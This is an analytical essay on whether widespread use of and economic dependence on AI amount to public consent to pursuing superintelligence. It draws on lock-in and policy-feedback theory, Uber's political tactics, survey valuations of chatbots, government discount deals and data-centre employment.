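# Mass adoption of AI, economic dependence on it, and whether they amount to public consent

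## The claim that using AI means agreeing to it

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a mass consumer product at the end of 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text on request. It spread quickly because anyone with a phone could start using it the same day. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an article in MIT Technology Review, ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, and half of American adults now use a chatbot. Employers have also brought AI into office work, and investors have invested heavily in AI companies and data centres.

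Many of the leading AI companies have a stated goal beyond today's chatbots, which is to build superintelligence, or AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some of the field's most eminent researchers think that building it could end in human extinction. Whether the public has agreed to the attempt is disputed. One side argues that the billion people who use AI have already agreed by using it. But if people come to rely on AI so heavily that they can't realistically refuse it, it is unclear how much their agreement would mean.

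### The Statement and its second condition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a thirty-word Statement on Superintelligence. O'Brien (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* that its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that people can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won computer science's highest award for research that led to modern AI, signed. So did Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, the conservative commentator. By the institute's own count, the list has since grown to 134,015 names.

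In March 2023, the institute had taken a blunter approach, with an open letter asking companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. No major developer did. The Statement sets no time limit and opposes building one particular thing until two conditions are met.

Scientific consensus is hard to reach, but people know roughly where to look for it, while public buy-in is vaguer. It usually means that the public agrees to a course of action, not merely that people use a product or don't protest. The thirty-word statement leaves open which public has to agree, which matters because a superintelligence built in California would be unlikely to stay there. It also leaves open what would show agreement, which might be a referendum, an act of a legislature or a run of opinion polls. Nobody has defined how strong "strong" buy-in must be.

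The public buy-in condition matters, though some supporters come close to overlooking it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the Statement, described it as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which covers the scientific condition but leaves out the public one. Yet the preamble lists harms that even a perfectly controllable superintelligence could do, such as people losing their economic value, their liberties or their say in how things go. Somebody would control such a system, and the buy-in condition is the only part of the Statement that gives everyone else a voice in whether they should.

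The organisers had their own way of finding out what the public wanted, which was to ask. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's press release, describes superintelligence as sorely lacking public buy-in and rests this on a poll that the institute released alongside the Statement. "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, remarks there. In that poll, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% of American adults wanted no superhuman AI ever and another 34% wanted it only after confirmation that it was safe and controllable. (The institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.)

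A public can warm to a new technology early, which counts against the complaint that no technology could meet a condition of public buy-in. A reader made that complaint in the comments under Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, arguing that every invention from the printing press to the mobile phone has set off a panic, so waiting for buy-in would mean waiting forever. But the economist Paul Krugman's *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?* cites Pew Research Center surveys showing that Americans held very positive views of computers and technology in 1999, and that 71% thought technology companies had a good effect on the country in 2015, when social media was still fairly new. Polls have not found the same early warmth toward AI.

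### "They're all using AI"

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in many AI companies, thinks pollsters are measuring the wrong thing. In an interview the firm released in January 2026, The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook* (2026), a colleague asked him whether society was becoming readier for AI. He began by describing several centuries of panics over machines and included the Statement among them, calling it a letter "that Prince Harry headlined of all people". He then argued that there are two ways to learn what the public thinks, asking people and watching what they do, and that the results often differ. He said American voters are "in a total panic" when asked about AI, but "if you watch the revealed preferences, they're all using AI".

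His examples are people who paste a quarrel with a boyfriend or girlfriend into ChatGPT and ask what the other person means, send it a photograph of a skin condition, or use it to save a report due on Monday. He explains the gap by saying that people overstate things when asked for their opinion, and act more calmly and rationally than they talk. He expects the argument to go back and forth for a while, and people's behavior to "ultimately" win. He predicts that in twenty years, or perhaps in one, everybody will be thankful to have the technology.

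Revealed preference, a term Andreessen borrows from economics, is the inference that people want what they choose, whatever they say in polls. If a shopper can afford either tea or coffee and buys tea every week, we infer that she prefers tea. The inference has force because answering a poll commits people to nothing, and alarm that never changes anyone's conduct may not be strong. Search Engine Journal's *Your Audience Uses AI But Doesn't Trust It* reports YouGov figures that are consistent with Andreessen's view. Among Americans who have some concern about using AI, 55% use it every week, compared with 61% of those who have none.

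But the inference holds only for options people actually had. Someone who opens a chatbot to write a difficult letter is choosing between writing it with help and writing it alone, and the companies will go on building whatever they are building either way. The choice is good evidence that the help is worth more to this person than the trouble or the subscription fee, but it is no evidence of whether they would want companies to pursue superintelligence, because nobody has ever offered them that choice. Andreessen's examples are all choices about using a product, whereas the Statement is about pursuing superintelligence.

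The word "all" is also too strong when the figure for American adults is half. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) describes a British report in which 42% of individuals deliberately limit their use. Krugman argues that a significant part of AI use is involuntary, because employers require it of their staff and technology companies push it on consumers who didn't seek it out. Usage figures count these people along with the enthusiasts.

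Downloading an app is one kind of behaviour that can show what people think of AI, and voting against a candidate for being too friendly to the AI industry is another. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Industry Thinks It Has a PR Problem*, an essay on Americans' hostility to AI, argues that voters have now passed judgment on the industry at the ballot box. It also notes that the people who embrace AI in their daily lives overlap considerably with those who want it restrained. The essay's explanation is that these people understand the trade-off and want both the product and control over the industry. The two positions are consistent, just as someone can drive to work and vote for speed limits.

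Andreessen has a stake in the outcome. He tells the interviewer that a fair amount of the firm's communications are aimed at Washington, and the firm has invested in companies whose future depends on what Washington does. This is a reason to check his argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. He predicts who will win but does not claim that users have consented. Others do make that claim, and the journalist Sigal Samuel responds in a Vox piece, also circulated as *Objection 1* (2024), that consent normally means informed consent.

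### Dependence and lock-in

Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe uses AI but would barely notice its absence. A person, firm or government depends on AI if losing it, or the money invested in it, would seriously harm them. Lock-in occurs when an earlier choice has become difficult or expensive to reverse, whether or not people still favour it.

Suppose an insurer closes its call centre and gives the claims to an AI system. Within a few months it depends on the system, because no staff are left to answer the phones. Everyone may be fine with that. But if the directors decide after two years that the old arrangement served customers better, and then find that they can't afford to hire and train new staff, they are locked in. They keep using the AI, and to an outsider this looks the same as being satisfied with it.

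This is a problem for revealed preference that can be put in one line. Let V(AI) be the value to the insurer of carrying on with AI, V(staff) the value of the old arrangement, and C the cost of going back. The insurer keeps the AI whenever

V(AI) > V(staff) − C.

When C is zero, keeping the AI shows that the insurer thinks it is better. As C grows, the insurer could keep the AI while thinking it increasingly worse. Heavy use is therefore good evidence of what people want if they could stop tomorrow, but very little evidence if they can't.

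People come to depend on AI through daily use, jobs and invested money. Daily use is the most visible, and includes the habits, skills and office routines that people build around a tool. The jobs include those at AI companies and those of the electricians and builders who put up data centres. The interviewer in the a16z conversation remarked that demand for these tradespeople has never been higher. But the industry that employs some voters may frighten others. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

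People are least likely to notice their dependence on AI when it comes through investments. Andreessen spoke of hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps trillions, "going into the ground" to meet demand for AI. Some of that money belongs to ordinary savers through pension funds and index funds, and governments tax what it earns. A retired teacher who has never used a chatbot can therefore depend on AI without knowing it.

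### Freeze or withdrawal

People who talk about "stopping AI" can mean a freeze or a withdrawal. A freeze would stop the development of more capable AI while existing systems keep running. A withdrawal would take away systems that people already use.

A school secretary who uses a chatbot to turn rough notes into letters to parents could keep using the same chatbot under a freeze on AI development, and would lose only improvements that nobody has seen yet. If the chatbot were withdrawn, the secretary would have to write the letters unaided.

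Daily use therefore gives the secretary a strong reason to fight a withdrawal but little reason to fight a freeze. For people with money invested in AI, it is closer to the reverse, because the price of a share in an AI company reflects what investors expect it to earn from products that don't exist yet. A freeze could wreck the retired teacher's pension fund while every existing chatbot went on working. It would also hurt construction jobs early. If investors are covering part of the cost of free chatbots in the hope of later profits, a freeze that ended that hope might end the free chatbots too, and the secretary would then face something like a withdrawal.

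The Statement calls for less than a freeze. Mowshowitz, who signed it, stresses that it would not stop anyone from building ordinary AI or using it for many purposes, and the press release quotes several signatories who want better AI tools for medicine and science. As written, the Statement poses no threat to the secretary.

Critics doubt that the prohibition would stay so narrow. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the same White House, made a more careful objection, reported by Mowshowitz. Ball did not see how existing research could continue in practice under a rule that forbids superintelligence until someone has shown it to be safe, and he thought the worldwide enforcement such a rule would need might itself be dangerous. If Ball is right about the research, the prohibition would become something close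 to a general freeze. Even that would be far from withdrawing the AI people already use. The difference matters for interpreting evidence about public attitudes, since a person who hears "prohibition" and imagines losing the AI they use is refusing something the Statement does not propose.

### Two questions

Surveys, experiments and votes can help show whether dependence on AI makes people less willing to refuse its further development, above all the building of superintelligence. Polling cannot settle whether support that comes from dependence should count as the public's agreement, because that is a moral question.

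The spread of AI can lead people to accept superintelligence by changing their beliefs about its dangers or by making them economically dependent on AI. Suppose two people opposed superintelligence in 2023 and both vote to allow it some years later. One has used AI every day in between and concluded that the old fears were exaggerated. The other is as frightened as before but now has a mortgage that a job at a data centre pays for. Both votes changed because AI spread through the economy, and a vote count would not distinguish them. Whether the second yes is as good as the first is a moral question. The answer is not obvious, because voters weigh their wages in every election and their ballots still count.

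If people who depend on AI turned out to refuse superintelligence as readily as anyone else, the moral question would still be interesting, but it would lose most of its practical importance.

Dependence on AI can grow out of ordinary commerce without anyone intending it. A company that wants revenue sells something useful at a low price, and customers rearrange their work around it. Neither Andreessen's account of the business nor Krugman's more hostile one involves a plan to win consent. Andreessen says the cost of running AI is falling, lower prices bring more use, and some five billion people already have the mobile internet connection that delivers it. Krugman says firms adopt AI partly because they expect it to raise productivity and partly because financial markets reward them for adopting it quickly, apparently without waiting for results.

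There is some sign that people inside the industry have thought about the public's power to refuse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, recalls colleagues there saying things like "We need to sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person across all kinds of tasks), because otherwise people would be angry and not let them build it. This is one man's memory of office talk, relayed by Mowshowitz, and his colleagues were talking about persuading people rather than making them dependent. Still, it suggests that some of the builders did not think they already had the public's agreement.

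## Theories of how dependence turns into political support

The insurer that closed its call centre keeps its AI system because going back would cost too much. Several more steps are needed to explain how that kind of dependence leads a voter not to support a ban on superintelligence. Economists, lawyers and political scientists worked out most of these steps by studying typewriters, pensions and taxis. Some of their theories explain only why people keep using something, while others explain why people would fight for it.

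### Why early choices stick

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled people choosing between rival technologies that improve as more people adopt them. As an invented example, suppose half of all firms prefer office system A, half prefer B, and they buy one at a time in random order. Each firm gets 10 points of value from having its favourite, plus 1 point for every firm already using the system it buys, because more users mean more trained staff and more add-ons. At first every firm buys its favourite, but chance eventually gives one system, say A, a lead of more than 10 buyers. From then on even firms that prefer B do better with A, so every firm buys A and the lead keeps growing.

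A subsidy worth 5 points to buyers of B might have helped early on, but it changes nothing once A is a hundred buyers ahead. Arthur concludes that the winner need not be the more efficient technology, that no one could have predicted the winner from supply and demand, and that standard taxes and subsidies can't easily dislodge it.

In *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), the political scientist Paul Pierson lists the four conditions that Arthur found behind this pattern: high set-up costs, skills that improve with use, gains from doing what others do, and a wish to back the likely winner. Office AI plausibly meets all four. A firm pays once to rebuild its routines around a chatbot, its staff get better at using it, its clients come to expect answers within minutes, and graduates learn the tools they think employers will want.

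Lock-in has smaller political consequences than it appears to. A firm that is stuck with system A but prefers B might welcome a law moving everyone to B together, since it can't switch alone while the others stay with A. Lock-in also predicts that people will keep using the systems they already have, and a freeze on new systems would leave those in place.

### Knowing too late

Arthur's buyers know what they are buying, but the British scholar David Collingridge worried about technologies whose effects nobody yet knows. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper on regulation, quotes the dilemma he set out in 1980: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people see the need, change has become slow and expensive. In his example, it would have been easy in 1908 to change how people built and used cars, but nobody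 could foresee the air pollution.

An established technology is harder to control partly because people have built habits and interests around it. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) cites resistance from users who have grown accustomed to a technology and formed social practices around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds resistance from constituencies with an interest in keeping it. If these accounts are right, the public could become less willing to restrain a technology even as evidence of its harm grows.

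Chatbots fit the pattern fairly well. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites the observation that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely. Superintelligence fits less neatly, because eminent researchers are warning about it before it exists. But nobody can yet show that they are right, so a government would have to act on a forecast and ask voters who already use and like earlier AI systems to accept that.

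Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. In their 2018 review of his work, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling list his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open and managing entrenchment. Roughly, he advised against relying so heavily on one technology that a mistake can't be corrected.

### Beneficiaries who organise

In the theory that political scientists call policy feedback, a government creates a benefit, and the people who receive it organise to protect it because they now have something to lose. A politician who later wants to cut the benefit faces a lobby that did not exist when the legislature voted for it. Pierson cites American Civil War veterans, who organised after the first increases in their pensions and demanded more.

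People also arrange their lives around a programme without joining any lobby. Under the American Social Security system, today's workers pay the pensions of today's retired. Replacing it with private pensions would require one generation to pay for its parents' retirement while saving for its own. Pierson argues that this made any major privatisation unthinkable for Ronald Reagan. Margaret Thatcher, who had similar aims, did bring about a major shift to private pensions in Britain, which had never built up a mature scheme of the same kind. Comparing two countries can't rule out other explanations, but it is the right sort of test because only one of them had come to depend on such a scheme.

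Without such a comparison, lock-in is easy to miss because, as Pierson points out, it usually shows up as an absence of conflict. The alternatives stop looking realistic, so nobody campaigns for them. If a parliament never debates a freeze, the public might be content, or it might be resigned.

AI is mostly a private industry, but the mechanism requires only beneficiaries with something to lose, such as a pensioner or a town that taxes a data centre. The mechanism can also create opponents. Pierson recounts that when American regulators in the early 1970s wrote rules that applied across many industries, executives who had never worked together discovered a common interest and built joint lobbies. AI also affects many occupations at once, and it could give illustrators and call-centre workers a common cause for the first time.

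Who organises depends on how the gains and losses are spread. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a ban would cost 10,000 people $50,000 each and benefit 100 million people by $10 each. The benefits would total $1 billion, twice the costs, but the ban could still fail because every loser will contact a legislator and hardly any winner will.

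People who fear extinction don't see their own stake as small, but part of Olson's argument still applies to them. A successful campaign against superintelligence would also protect people who took no part in it, so even a frightened person is tempted to leave the campaigning to others. The same logic makes AI users politically weak, because a billion people with a modest stake each would find it very hard to organise unless somebody did it for them.

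### Companies that enlist their users

New York's limits on taxi numbers were a textbook case of Olson's problem, since they were worth a lot to the owners of licences and cost each passenger a little. Uber, the ride-hailing company, overcame that problem for taxi passengers. The city had gone from about 12,000 licensed cabs to about 13,000 in seventy-five years, and Uber added almost 12,000 cars in four years.

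The law professors Pollman and Barry (2017) use "regulatory entrepreneurship" to mean running a business in which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. The 2016 manuscript of their article describes the steps. The company enters a market where its legal position is doubtful. It then tries to become "too big to ban" by growing as fast as it can, if necessary by selling below cost, as Uber did when it paid part of its passengers' fares. When officials act, it asks its customers to object.

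In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limits that Uber opposed. The company added a "de Blasio" button to its app that purported to show service under his policy. Users who pressed it saw a twenty-five-minute wait and a link to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan, at least for a time.

Barry and Pollman argue that the tactic works best for a company that can add users cheaply, deals with them often, knows a good deal about them, and has both affluent and sympathetic customers. Chatbot companies seem to meet most of these conditions. Their users consult them about private matters that people did not share with Uber, such as love affairs and skin conditions. Investors also know the strategy. The manuscript quotes Marc Andreessen repeating a lawyer's advice about bitcoin, that regulators would fight over who should regulate it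 and the venture capitalist's job was "to sneak through the fight".

But a "de Blasio" button for a freeze on AI development would have no change to show users, because the chatbot would work exactly as it had the day before. Uber's passengers were defending a service they stood to lose. To turn its users against a freeze, an AI company would first have to convince them that they would lose the chatbot, and a label like "Stop AI" helps to convince them.

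Enlisting users isn't necessarily undemocratic. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) finds overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback in it, and Barry and Pollman think popular support is usually a good sign that a change in the law is an improvement. They make exceptions for cases where users are poorly informed or outsiders bear the harm, as when a town relaxes its pollution rules on a river that also runs through other towns. A superintelligence that one country's voters allowed, and everyone else had to live with, would raise the second problem on a much larger scale.

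### What writers on AI have made of this

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett asks whether governments would still be able to restrain AI if they decided to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that wants an international halt to the race toward superintelligence. He lists ways governments could lose that ability. Most are technical, such as AI chips spreading to places where nobody can count them, but the political ones include "societal dependence and public support". He argues that as AI works its way into the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the most visible drawbacks of restraint will grow, even if the risks of continuing are larger. Meanwhile, investors are building data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving.

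Barnett rates this dependence "difficult" to reverse, in his judgement and not from measurement. He considers it easier to reverse than the spread of more efficient training methods, which he calls almost impossible to reverse, but harder than the political influence of AI companies, which he thinks governments could undo. He also says that dependence and company influence aggravate each other, much as Uber's passengers and lobbyists reinforced each other. But he acknowledges that people who lose their jobs to AI, or suffer from criminals' use of it, may turn against it.

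In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to the reverse dependence, that of institutions on people. They observe that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, audiences and soldiers. If AI does that work instead, these institutions no longer need people, and the public loses much of its leverage.

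Firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that put AI in charge. Workers and employers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes it harder to go back, even before the AI arrives. As more of culture and social life passes through AI, people who abstain lose more of their social connections. And states that live on taxes from AI profits have less reason to please their citizens, as in some countries that live on oil revenue.

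Kulveit and colleagues argue that these pressures strengthen one another, even if nobody plans it. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. Government support for people who lose their jobs can also backfire, because they then depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

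The argument depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in nearly all kinds of work, which the paper treats as a future possibility. If the argument is right, a public could lose the power to refuse without changing its mind. Opinion polls might still show opposition to superintelligence, but that opposition would count for less each year.

### One voter's sums

A simple model separates the ways in which dependence could change a vote. Let h be the harm a voter expects if advanced AI goes badly, expressed in dollars, and q the amount by which she thinks a ban would reduce the probability of that harm. Let A, W and S be what the ban would cost her in access to AI, wages and savings. She votes for the ban when

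q × h > A + W + S.

A hypothetical electrician wires data centres, does her paperwork with a chatbot and has a pension in an index fund. All the numbers in this example are invented and cover the next five years. She values avoiding a catastrophe at $1,000,000 and thinks a ban would make one less likely by 1 percentage point, so the expected benefit to her is $10,000. She believes only future systems are dangerous, so this benefit is the same whether the ban only stops new systems (a freeze) or also removes existing ones (a withdrawal).

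| Invented figures, in dollars | Freeze | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm avoided | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Loss of access | 500 | 6,000 |
| Loss of wages | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Loss of savings | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Total loss | 7,500 | 15,000 |
| Her vote | For | Against |

The freeze would cost her $500 in lost access and $7,000 in wages and savings, compared with $6,000 and $9,000 for a withdrawal. She would support the freeze if she thought it cut the risk by more than 0.75 of a percentage point, and a withdrawal if she thought it cut the risk by more than 1.5 points.

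If she comes to rely on the chatbot three times as heavily, access is worth $18,000 to her and the improvements she would miss under a freeze are worth $1,500. The freeze then costs her $8,500, and she still votes for it. If instead her use stays the same but the building boom continues, a freeze would take $6,000 of her wages and $5,000 of her savings. With the $500 of improvements she would miss, it would cost her $11,500, and she votes against it, though she is as frightened as before. In this model, daily use hardly affects the vote on a freeze, but jobs and investments can decide it.

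A voter weighing her losses should count only future ones. The money that her pension fund has already spent on AI shares is a sunk cost, which no vote can recover, so the relevant loss is how far the shares would fall from today's price.

Barnett's main concession to public opinion rests on the same distinction between a freeze and a withdrawal. He wants governments to cap the computing power used to train new models but let people keep running existing ones, which he says would reduce the material and political burden of restraint. It would do so mainly by shrinking A, with much less effect on W and S.

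The offer is also temporary, because it is safe only while no existing model is catastrophically dangerous. Barnett includes in that category any model that could substantially help to build a dangerous successor. Once such a model exists, governments would have to monitor how people run it, perhaps even on small clusters of chips. If they couldn't trust the monitoring, their last resort would be to switch chips off. The electrician's situation would then be close to the one in the right-hand column, although she would also have more to fear.

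Loss aversion, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made famous, is the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size. If she counts every loss double, her lost wages and savings under a freeze count as $14,000, while the missed improvements, which she never had, still count as $500. If the catastrophe feels remote and she leaves it at $10,000, she votes against the freeze. If she can picture it as losing everything she has, it doubles to $20,000 and she votes for the freeze. Loss aversion therefore helps whichever side makes its losses more vivid, and a lower balance on a pension statement is more vivid than a forecast of catastrophe.

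W is negative for some voters, such as an office clerk who expects AI to take her job and would gain wages from a freeze. She might vote for one even if she has no fear of catastrophe. The model also assumes that people vote with their own money in mind, but many think about the country or follow their party. A single ballot almost never decides the outcome, so the electrician can also vote according to her fears with almost no effect on her wages.

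### Support, resentment or neither

If dependence creates support, people with more at stake should be more willing to let AI development continue than similar people with less. The gap should appear in votes, and in experiments that randomly give people access to AI or shares in AI companies, so that the results don't just reflect enthusiasts choosing to buy them. The electrician's calculation suggests that investors and construction workers should resist a freeze more than users do.

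If dependence causes resentment, hostility to AI should rise with its use. The hostility should be strongest among people who had little choice, such as staff whose employers require them to use it, and among those who expect it to replace them. Judging by Pierson's business lobbies, this hostility would become organised, and groups with little in common would campaign together.

Dependence might also do neither, because people may separate the product from the pursuit of superintelligence. Heavy users would then oppose superintelligence about as often as everyone else, but they could still protest furiously if someone took the product away, as the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States helps show. So the evidence has to include both what people say about a freeze and how they react to losing the product.

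## How much people and economies now rely on AI

The electrician and her losses were hypothetical, but economists have estimated parts of all three: what access to AI is worth to users, how much work the building boom supports, and how much of the country's wealth depends on it. The figures for access come from a careful survey, and those for national income come from a well-established economic model. The figures for jobs are weaker, and some come from a group that campaigns for the technology industry.

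### What users would take to give up chatbots

Most people pay nothing for the chatbots they use, so sales are a poor measure of what they would lose without them. Economists can instead estimate willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give up something they already have. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated this amount for American adults who use tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

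They asked each person whether they would give up all such tools for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. Each person saw only one offer, so nobody could hold out for a better one. Because the sums were assigned at random, the people offered $20 should resemble those offered $200, and the share who refused each sum shows how strongly users as a whole want to keep their access.

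The researchers surveyed about 1,500 users in July 2025 and 2,000 in March 2026. Between the two surveys, the mean willingness to accept rose from $98 to $124.50 a month, and the median, the sum at which half of users would take the money, rose from about $3.40 to $11.40. (The paper gives the earlier median as $2.27 in some passages.) In a smaller survey of 502 people in late 2024, the median was 52 cents. Multiplying the March mean by 115 million American users and twelve months gives $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion.

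The mean is eleven times the median because a minority of users value chatbots very highly and many others hardly value them at all. Twelve percent of respondents turned down $500. Although the researchers cap valuations at $500, this group contributes about $60 of the $124.50 mean. If everyone valued chatbots as the median user does, the national total would be about $16 billion.

For a politician considering withdrawing chatbots, how their value is distributed among users matters more than the total. Some 58 million Americans would apparently give up every chatbot for a month for about the price of lunch. The paper's formula, applied to the published mean and median, suggests that about three in ten users would refuse $100 and nearly 14 million would refuse $500. People who refuse these sums in a survey may not write to a legislator, but they are the most likely to fight a withdrawal, and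 Olson's argument suggests that a minority like this can prevail.

How often people use AI predicts these valuations better than their income or education does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, after adjusting for other differences, the median valuation was $36.90 a month higher among regular users than among infrequent ones. Using AI at work added $9.10. Income made little difference, and a college degree made no clear difference.

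The survey's designers acknowledge its weaknesses. It was hypothetical, since the researchers neither paid people nor cut off their access, and people may answer differently when the money is real. The respondents came from an online panel, whose members are probably keener on technology than most people. The survey also asked about only a month without AI. People can put off some tasks for a month but not for a year, so the researchers suspect that a year without AI would cost people more than twelve times the monthly sum.

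Respondents also had to imagine losing access alone, while their colleagues and classmates kept theirs. A ban covering everyone might hurt less, because nobody would fall behind, or more, because services that run on AI would also stop working.

The survey asked users about withdrawal, not a freeze, but the change between the two surveys gives a rough idea of what they would lose from a freeze. If a freeze had begun in July 2025, and the whole rise in the mean since then came from better models, the freeze would have been costing the average user about $26.50 a month by March 2026, compared with $124.50 for withdrawal. Some of the rise surely came from people getting used to the tools, which would lower the cost of a freeze, although the arrival of new and lighter users may have hidden part of the gain.

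Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the same measure, puts the total value at $183 billion in July 2026, 58% more than a year earlier. But the value per user fell slightly after March, and all the growth since then came from new users. People who take up a technology late probably need it less.

Browsing records can be used to check what people say in surveys. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) followed browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Because people who choose ChatGPT may differ from people who don't, they predicted adoption from the share of each household's 2021 browsing, before ChatGPT existed, that was of a kind a chatbot could later replace. They estimate that adopting ChatGPT left time on useful tasks unchanged and increased leisure browsing more than fourfold. Their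 explanation is that people did the same chores about twice as efficiently and had more time left over. The size of the leisure estimate calls for some caution, and the data leave out phones. But if the explanation is right, many households have replaced old ways of looking things up with a faster one and would notice losing it.

Firms rely on AI less than the number of users suggests. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by Federal Reserve staff, reports that adoption is growing fast but most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Companies that no longer have the staff to work without AI are not yet typical.

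### Free and nearly free access

Only a quarter of the users in the March survey had a paid subscription, even counting those paid for by employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their $172 billion estimate with consumer spending on generative AI of about $14 billion worldwide in 2025. Users keep most of the benefit, which is one reason AI use has spread so quickly.

Whether companies provide free access below cost depends on what counts as a cost. Every answer uses chips and electricity, so a user who pays nothing and sees no advertising costs the company money. The company may still expect to earn that money back from users who later pay, as a shop does when it gives away samples. The investment strategist David Roche writes in Engelsberg Ideas' *The AI trade is too big not to fail* (2026) that the largest AI companies are spending more than their cash flow can cover and now need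 to borrow. That doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from free users, because the companies also spend money on data centres and training new models.

Governments have received similar offers. In August 2025 OpenAI agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, to supply ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. MeriTalk's *GSA Expands OneGov Offerings With OpenAI’s ChatGPT* reports that from October 2026 agencies pay for what they use, at half the normal rate, until the end of 2028. OpenAI has also waived its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month and opened the offer to state, local and tribal governments. More than a million government employees already had access, according to the company, and about 23 million could now get it. On 4 December OpenAI announced similar terms for California's state and local agencies.

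Anthropic also replaced its $1 offer to federal agencies with a 40% discount on metered use in October 2026. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) cites the company's own figures, which show that use in civilian federal agencies had grown about twentyfold in a year.

Software vendors commonly offer a nearly free first year and then start charging. An official at the purchasing agency explained the $1 deals by saying that agencies wanted to try the tools before committing to a long purchase. The new contracts impose no minimum spending, and an agency can formally leave whenever it likes, but leaving would be difficult after its staff have spent a year fitting their work around the tool.

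Some offers cover whole populations. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership with Malta that gives any citizen who completes a short course on using AI a free year of ChatGPT Plus, a paid version. A list of national deals in the Miami Herald includes free ChatGPT Plus for every citizen of the United Arab Emirates, though this seems inconsistent with OpenAI's description of the Maltese scheme as a world first. According to the same list, Estonia gives an educational version to all secondary school students and teachers.

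South Korea is building its own free AI service, using mostly Korean models, and plans to launch it fully by the end of 2026. One reason is that officials worry that citizens who rely on free versions of foreign chatbots are exposed to new limits and price rises, according to TechRadar's *'Other governments will be watching this closely'*. Koreans would then depend on their own government for the subsidy. That may be safer, but voters who like the free service would still have a reason to protect the industry behind it.

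The companies' published reasons for these offers are commercial and practical, though the offers could be read as a campaign to buy public support. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, said that the Maltese scheme would speed up adoption. OpenAI also has political aims, which it states openly. *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections* (Jones, 2026) describes proposals to candidates from the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane. They included free access to basic AI tools, and he presented them as a way to give everyone a fair chance. Lehane also told Fortune (2026) that AI companies must do a much better job of explaining to people why the technology will be good for them. Neither of his statements describes free access as a way to make people unwilling to refuse what comes next.

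### Jobs and local taxes

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic employ thousands of people, which is too few to sway a national election. Most of the new work is in building data centres. The American Edge Project, a group that campaigns for the technology industry, counts nearly 2,800 American data centres planned or under construction, according to Bove (2026) in *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*. The group expects them to create 4.7 million temporary jobs and nearly 700,000 permanent ones, or roughly 250 permanent jobs per site. Bove also cites Brookings Institution researchers who found that the local benefits of a typical large data centre fall substantially once construction ends.

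These forecasts probably overstate what the country would lose, because many of the workers would have found other jobs. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised Barack Obama, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that data-centre construction and equipment have, on net, lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage point, or about 170,000 people in a labour force of about 170 million. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brings the reduction to 0.3 points, or about half a million people.

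The electrician's prospects depend on what other work is available. Furman reports that over the past year spending on commercial and industrial construction other than data centres and power fell by 13%, after allowing for costs, and spending on factories fell by 22%. If data-centre work stopped tomorrow, she would be looking for a job in a poor market. The boom is partly responsible for that, because it adds demand to an economy already near full employment, which pushes up interest rates and discourages other building. A freeze would first take away her present job, and only gradually make others easier to find.

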